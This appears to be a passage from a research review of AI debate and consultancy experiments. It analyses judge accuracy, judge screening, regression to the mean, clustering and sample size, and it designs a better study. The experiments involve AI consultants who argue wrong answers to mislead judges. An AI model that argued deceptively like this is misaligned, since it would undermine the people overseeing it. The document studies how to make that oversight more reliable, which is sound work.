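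A model's gap between debate and consultancy accuracy also doesn't predict the gap for people, even when the two are equally accurate in debates. Qwen was almost as accurate as people in COVID-19 debates, but its gap was nearly twice as large because, like GPT-4-Turbo on stories, it scored barely above chance with a consultant (about 52%). Experiments with a model that accepts whatever a consultant argues will overestimate how much debate improves people's accuracy over consultancy, and experiments with a model that can already answer the questions will probably underestimate it.

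The ranking of debate above consultancy held up better across judges and experiments than any other result. Debate did better with both human and model judges on all three sets of questions, although its leads on the technology questions could be due to chance, and Kenton and colleagues found the same order across their tasks. A model is a reasonable substitute for a human judge when comparing debate with a consultant who is wrong half the time, provided the model does not already know the answers and its verdicts stay the same when the arguments are reordered.

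Language models are not reliable substitutes for human judges in every comparison. On the technology questions, people were more accurate after a debate than before it, while Claude appeared to be less accurate, so researchers cannot use a model to tell whether people judge better with debate than with no help. A model that benefits little from rebuttals is also not a safe substitute when researchers are deciding how many rounds to include in a debate for human judges.

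## Separating the effect of judges from screening, task and chance

The New York University judges were right in 84% of debates, while the Mechanical Turk workers were right about 71% of the time when they had arguments to read. The 13-point difference does not measure the effect of the judges, because almost everything else about the two experiments also differed.

### What changed along with the judges

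The table compares the four experiments in which people judged questions about QuALITY stories.

| | Mechanical Turk workers | Freelancers | New York University | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to five minutes per judgment | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Advocates | Freelance writers | The same arguments, plus counter-arguments | Participants or GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
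| Questions kept | Those with a tempting wrong answer | Those with a tempting wrong answer | Hard ones that every untimed reader got right | The same, if every untimed reader also found them unambiguous |
| Length | One turn | Two turns | Until the judge stopped | Three rounds |
| Feedback | After every question | After every question | After every session, plus group meetings | In the first week only |
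| Pay | $0.15 a question, plus $0.40 if right | Bonuses that depended on confidence | Hourly wage and a leaderboard | $35 an hour |

Any of these differences could change judge accuracy even if the judges were equally skilled. For example, the two later experiments dropped every question that an untimed reader got wrong. Suppose one question in ten is so ambiguous that judges can only guess. A judge who is right 80% of the time overall would score 83% without those questions.

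Parrish and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers became more accurate with practice, improving by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The improvement was similar with and without arguments, so practice seems to have raised overall accuracy without changing the effect of the arguments.

Accuracy can also vary when the judges stay the same. Khan and colleagues' annotators scored between 86% and 92% when reading different batches of finished debates. The batches differed in their questions and in the debaters' strength and instructions. Some had only 16 questions, so chance probably explains part of the six-point range.

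Comparing debate with consultancy inside one study is safer, because anything that affects both protocols equally cancels out. However, some conditions can still differ between the protocols. Carro and colleagues adjusted pay as their study went on, and debate judges ended up earning an average of £16.93 an hour, while consultancy judges earned £11.48. The pay gap may not have affected the results, but the study's design can't rule out an effect.

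### What each kind of screening selects for

Researchers have screened judges by their correct answers, by their agreement and explanations, and by their approval rate on a recruitment platform. Each method selects a different kind of judge.

Screening judges by their correct answers selects for luck as well as the skills the test measures. The freelancers' test favoured people who could search a text quickly. A test made up only of debates would favour people who are good at judging debates, so the screening itself could widen the gap between debate and consultancy results.

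Khan and colleagues' screening on agreement and written explanations needed no answer key. They divided the 24 screening questions equally between debate and consultancy, so the test did not favour either protocol. A formula shows how often the majority has to be right for agreement to pick out the better judges. If a judge is right with probability a, the majority is right with probability M, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

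agreement with the majority = aM + (1 − a)(1 − M)

When the majority is right on 90% of questions, a judge with 80% accuracy agrees with it 74% of the time and a judge with 60% accuracy agrees 58% of the time, so screening keeps the better judge. When the majority is right on 40% of questions, the better judge agrees 44% of the time and the worse judge 48%, so screening keeps the worse one. Scoring explanations might help with these misleading questions, but it favours people who write well.

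A platform approval rate is the loosest of these filters. Carro and colleagues required 95% on Prolific, and Parrish and colleagues required 98% on Mechanical Turk before giving workers a reading test. Workers earn a high rate by satisfying the people who post tasks, and those tasks may have nothing to do with weighing arguments. The filter removes some careless workers and leaves a broad range of ability, which is useful if the aim is to learn how the public would judge.

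Carro and colleagues also excluded people who failed an attention check given after the debate or consultancy. Excluding people at that point can make the two groups less comparable. For example, if more people failed the check after consultancy because it bored them, the remaining consultancy judges would be more attentive than the remaining debate judges.

### Why the best pilot judges do worse the second time

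Parrish and colleagues described their judging task as noisy and selected the top half of the freelancers in a pilot. To illustrate the effect of this kind of selection with invented numbers, suppose 32 people judge 20 questions each, and their true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points.

Luck adds more variation than skill does. For someone with 70% accuracy, the standard deviation of a score on 20 questions is

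√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 10 points

The pilot scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11 points. In a bell curve, the top half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the 16 best judges score about 79%. But only about a fifth of the variance in scores comes from skill (5² out of 5² + 10²), so only about a fifth of their nine-point lead over the mean does too. On new questions, they would average about 72%, and the 16 rejected judges would rise from about 61% to 68%.

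This is called regression to the mean. A researcher who saw the chosen judges fall from 79% in a pilot to 72% in the main experiment might blame the arguments used there, even though only the judges' luck had changed.

The selected judges in this example are also only about two points better than the original 32, so comparing them with unscreened judges would be a weak test of whether skill matters. With 100 pilot questions each, the top half would score about 75% in the pilot and 73% afterwards. Even choosing the half with the highest true ability would give an average of only 74%.

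### Many judgments from few judges

Khan and colleagues' main test produced 953 judgments, but they came from only 21 people. If one annotator is unusually easy to deceive, that person's mistakes appear many times. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per judge, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same judge. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

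Khan and colleagues did not publish ρ, but the New York University model gives a rough idea of it. For right-or-wrong answers, ρ is approximately p(1 − p) times the variance between judges in log-odds, where p is average accuracy. Michael and colleagues estimated that variance at 0.5 in human consultancy, counting both general skill and skill specific to consultancy. If the annotators varied as much, then at 78% accuracy

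ρ ≈ 0.78 × 0.22 × 0.5 ≈ 0.086

Each annotator judged about 23 consultancies, so the design effect is 1 + 22 × 0.086, or about 2.9. The roughly 475 consultancy judgments would then carry as much information as about 165 independent ones. In debate, where the estimated variance is only 0.2, about 475 judgments would carry as much information as 325 independent ones.

The comparison between protocols loses less precision than this because every annotator judged both. A generally good annotator raises both scores, and most of that effect cancels when we subtract one from the other. Using the same estimates, clustering raises the standard error of debate's lead from about 2.4 points to 3.2. A 10-point lead is still about three standard errors from zero, so clustering is unlikely to account for it.

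Judgments also cluster by question. The annotators judged only 47 questions, and adding more judges would not show whether the result holds for other questions. Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the choice of story or question determined who won, but they had fewer than three human debates per story on average, so they could easily have missed an effect.

Ten thousand verdicts from one language model can measure that model's accuracy very precisely, but they can't show how much judges differ, because they all come from a single judge.

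### How many judgments a study needs

Suppose the true accuracies are 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs this many independent judgments under each protocol:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.192) / 0.10² ≈ 256

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% threshold with the 80% chance of detection.

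Showing that judges change the gap is harder. Suppose one population scores 84% and 74%, while another scores 75% under both protocols. The study now has to estimate four accuracies, and the chance error in each one adds to the total:

n = 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.192 + 0.1875 + 0.1875) / 0.10² ≈ 550

To detect a difference between the two gaps, the study would need 550 judgments in each of four cells, or 2,200 in all, compared with 512 for a single gap. If the second population's gap were 5 points instead of zero, the difference between the gaps would be half as large. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the study would need about 2,200 judgments per cell, or 8,800 in all.

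The next table shows how many judgments each human comparison actually had.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| New York University, human advocates | 154 | 96 |
| Annotators | about 475 | about 475 |
| COVID-19, mainstream | 232 | 227 |
| COVID-19, skeptical | 216 | 221 |
| Carro and colleagues' participants | 92 | 80 |

Even without allowing for clustering, only the annotators' experiment and the combined COVID-19 sample had enough judgments to detect a single 10-point gap reliably. With the New York University sample sizes, a true gap between 84% and 74% would be statistically significant slightly less than half the time.

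None of these experiments was large enough to compare gaps between populations. The COVID-19 study came closest. Its two belief groups had gaps of 15.2 and 4.7 points, but if the true gaps were that far apart, a study of its size would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the gap was similar in both groups.

Carro and colleagues calculated in advance how many people they needed to test whether the effect of the protocol depends on prior belief. Assuming a "medium" effect, they arrived at a minimum of 200 people, or 20 in each of ten cells. A "medium" effect means that the typical size of the interaction in each cell is a quarter of the ordinary variation between people in the same cell.

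For right-or-wrong answers near 50% accuracy, that variation is 50 points, so a medium interaction has to shift each cell by about 12.5 points. With two protocols and two groups, the shift in each cell is a quarter of the difference between the groups' gaps between protocols. The gaps would therefore have to differ by about 50 points, such as a 60-point lead for debate in one group and a 10-point lead in the other. No human study has found a difference close to that, so the calculation gave little protection against missing a realistic effect.

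### A study that could separate the explanations

In a decisive study, researchers would generate each debate and consultancy transcript once and have two or more populations of judges evaluate it. Every population would then see the same weak quotations and lucky arguments. Khan and colleagues instead made a new transcript for every annotator.

The arguments would also have to suit both judge populations equally. Khan and colleagues found that judges were less accurate in debate when a model other than the judge had picked the most persuasive arguments. Using one of the judges to pick the arguments could therefore create a difference in accuracy between the populations that is unrelated to skill.

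Each judge would take part in both debate and consultancy, in random order, and never see the same story twice. Khan and colleagues also chose each consultant's answer at random, instead of giving every judge an equal number of honest and dishonest consultants. With equal numbers, a judge who had agreed with several consultants in a row could guess that the next was probably lying. They corrected for any imbalance by taking the average of judges' accuracy with honest consultants and their accuracy with dishonest ones.

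The researchers would fix the screening rules before collecting any data, and measure skill on separate questions from both protocols. They could also keep a random sample of the people who fail the screening. Those who passed and those who failed would then have the same background, recruitment and pay, and differ mainly in what the screening measured. As the pilot example shows, the test would have to be long enough that luck alone didn't decide who passed.

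Giving all judges the same transcripts does not test how well they question a consultant. To test this, some judges should hold live consultancies, and judges from the other population should later read the transcripts. If the readers judge these transcripts as well as the questioners' own population does, the two populations differ mainly in questioning. The researchers would have to remove remarks that reveal the questioner's opinion. Khan and colleagues similarly cut the judge's final comment when they trained a model on the New York University debates, because judges often said there which answer they favoured.

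To test whether the task explains the conflicting results, the experiment would let judges skim the story in half of the sessions and hide it in the rest. This would show whether debate's lead depends on the judges' skill, access to the story or both, and whether debate leads in every condition.

The main test would compare the two populations' gaps (the interaction). A significant gap in only one population would not show that the gaps differ. A null result would also need a margin of error. With 550 independent judgments per cell, the 95% confidence interval would extend about seven points either side of the estimate, so the study could rule out only a large difference.

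The researchers would also have to decide in advance whether to measure the interaction in percentage points or log-odds. If debate raised accuracy from 74% to 84%, the same change in log-odds would raise it from 50% to 65% or from 90% to 94%. Debate's advantage would be 15 points for judges starting at 50% and 4 points for those starting at 90%, although it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by the same amount for both. Reporting both measures would show whether the advantage was smaller among skilled judges only because they had less room to improve.

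Such a study is affordable with AI advocates. Suppose each judge reads ten debates and ten consultancies, and the part of ρ that does not cancel between protocols is 0.05. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, which raises the requirement from 550 to about 800 judgments per cell. The study would need 80 judges from each population and 3,200 judgments in all.

Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments, including training and pilots, in a little over a thousand hours of annotators' time. At that rate, 3,200 judgments would take about 500 hours and cost roughly $17,500 at the $35 an hour they paid. Comparing hidden and visible stories would double the judgments to 6,400, about as many as they collected. Live questioning and expert judges would each add to the cost.
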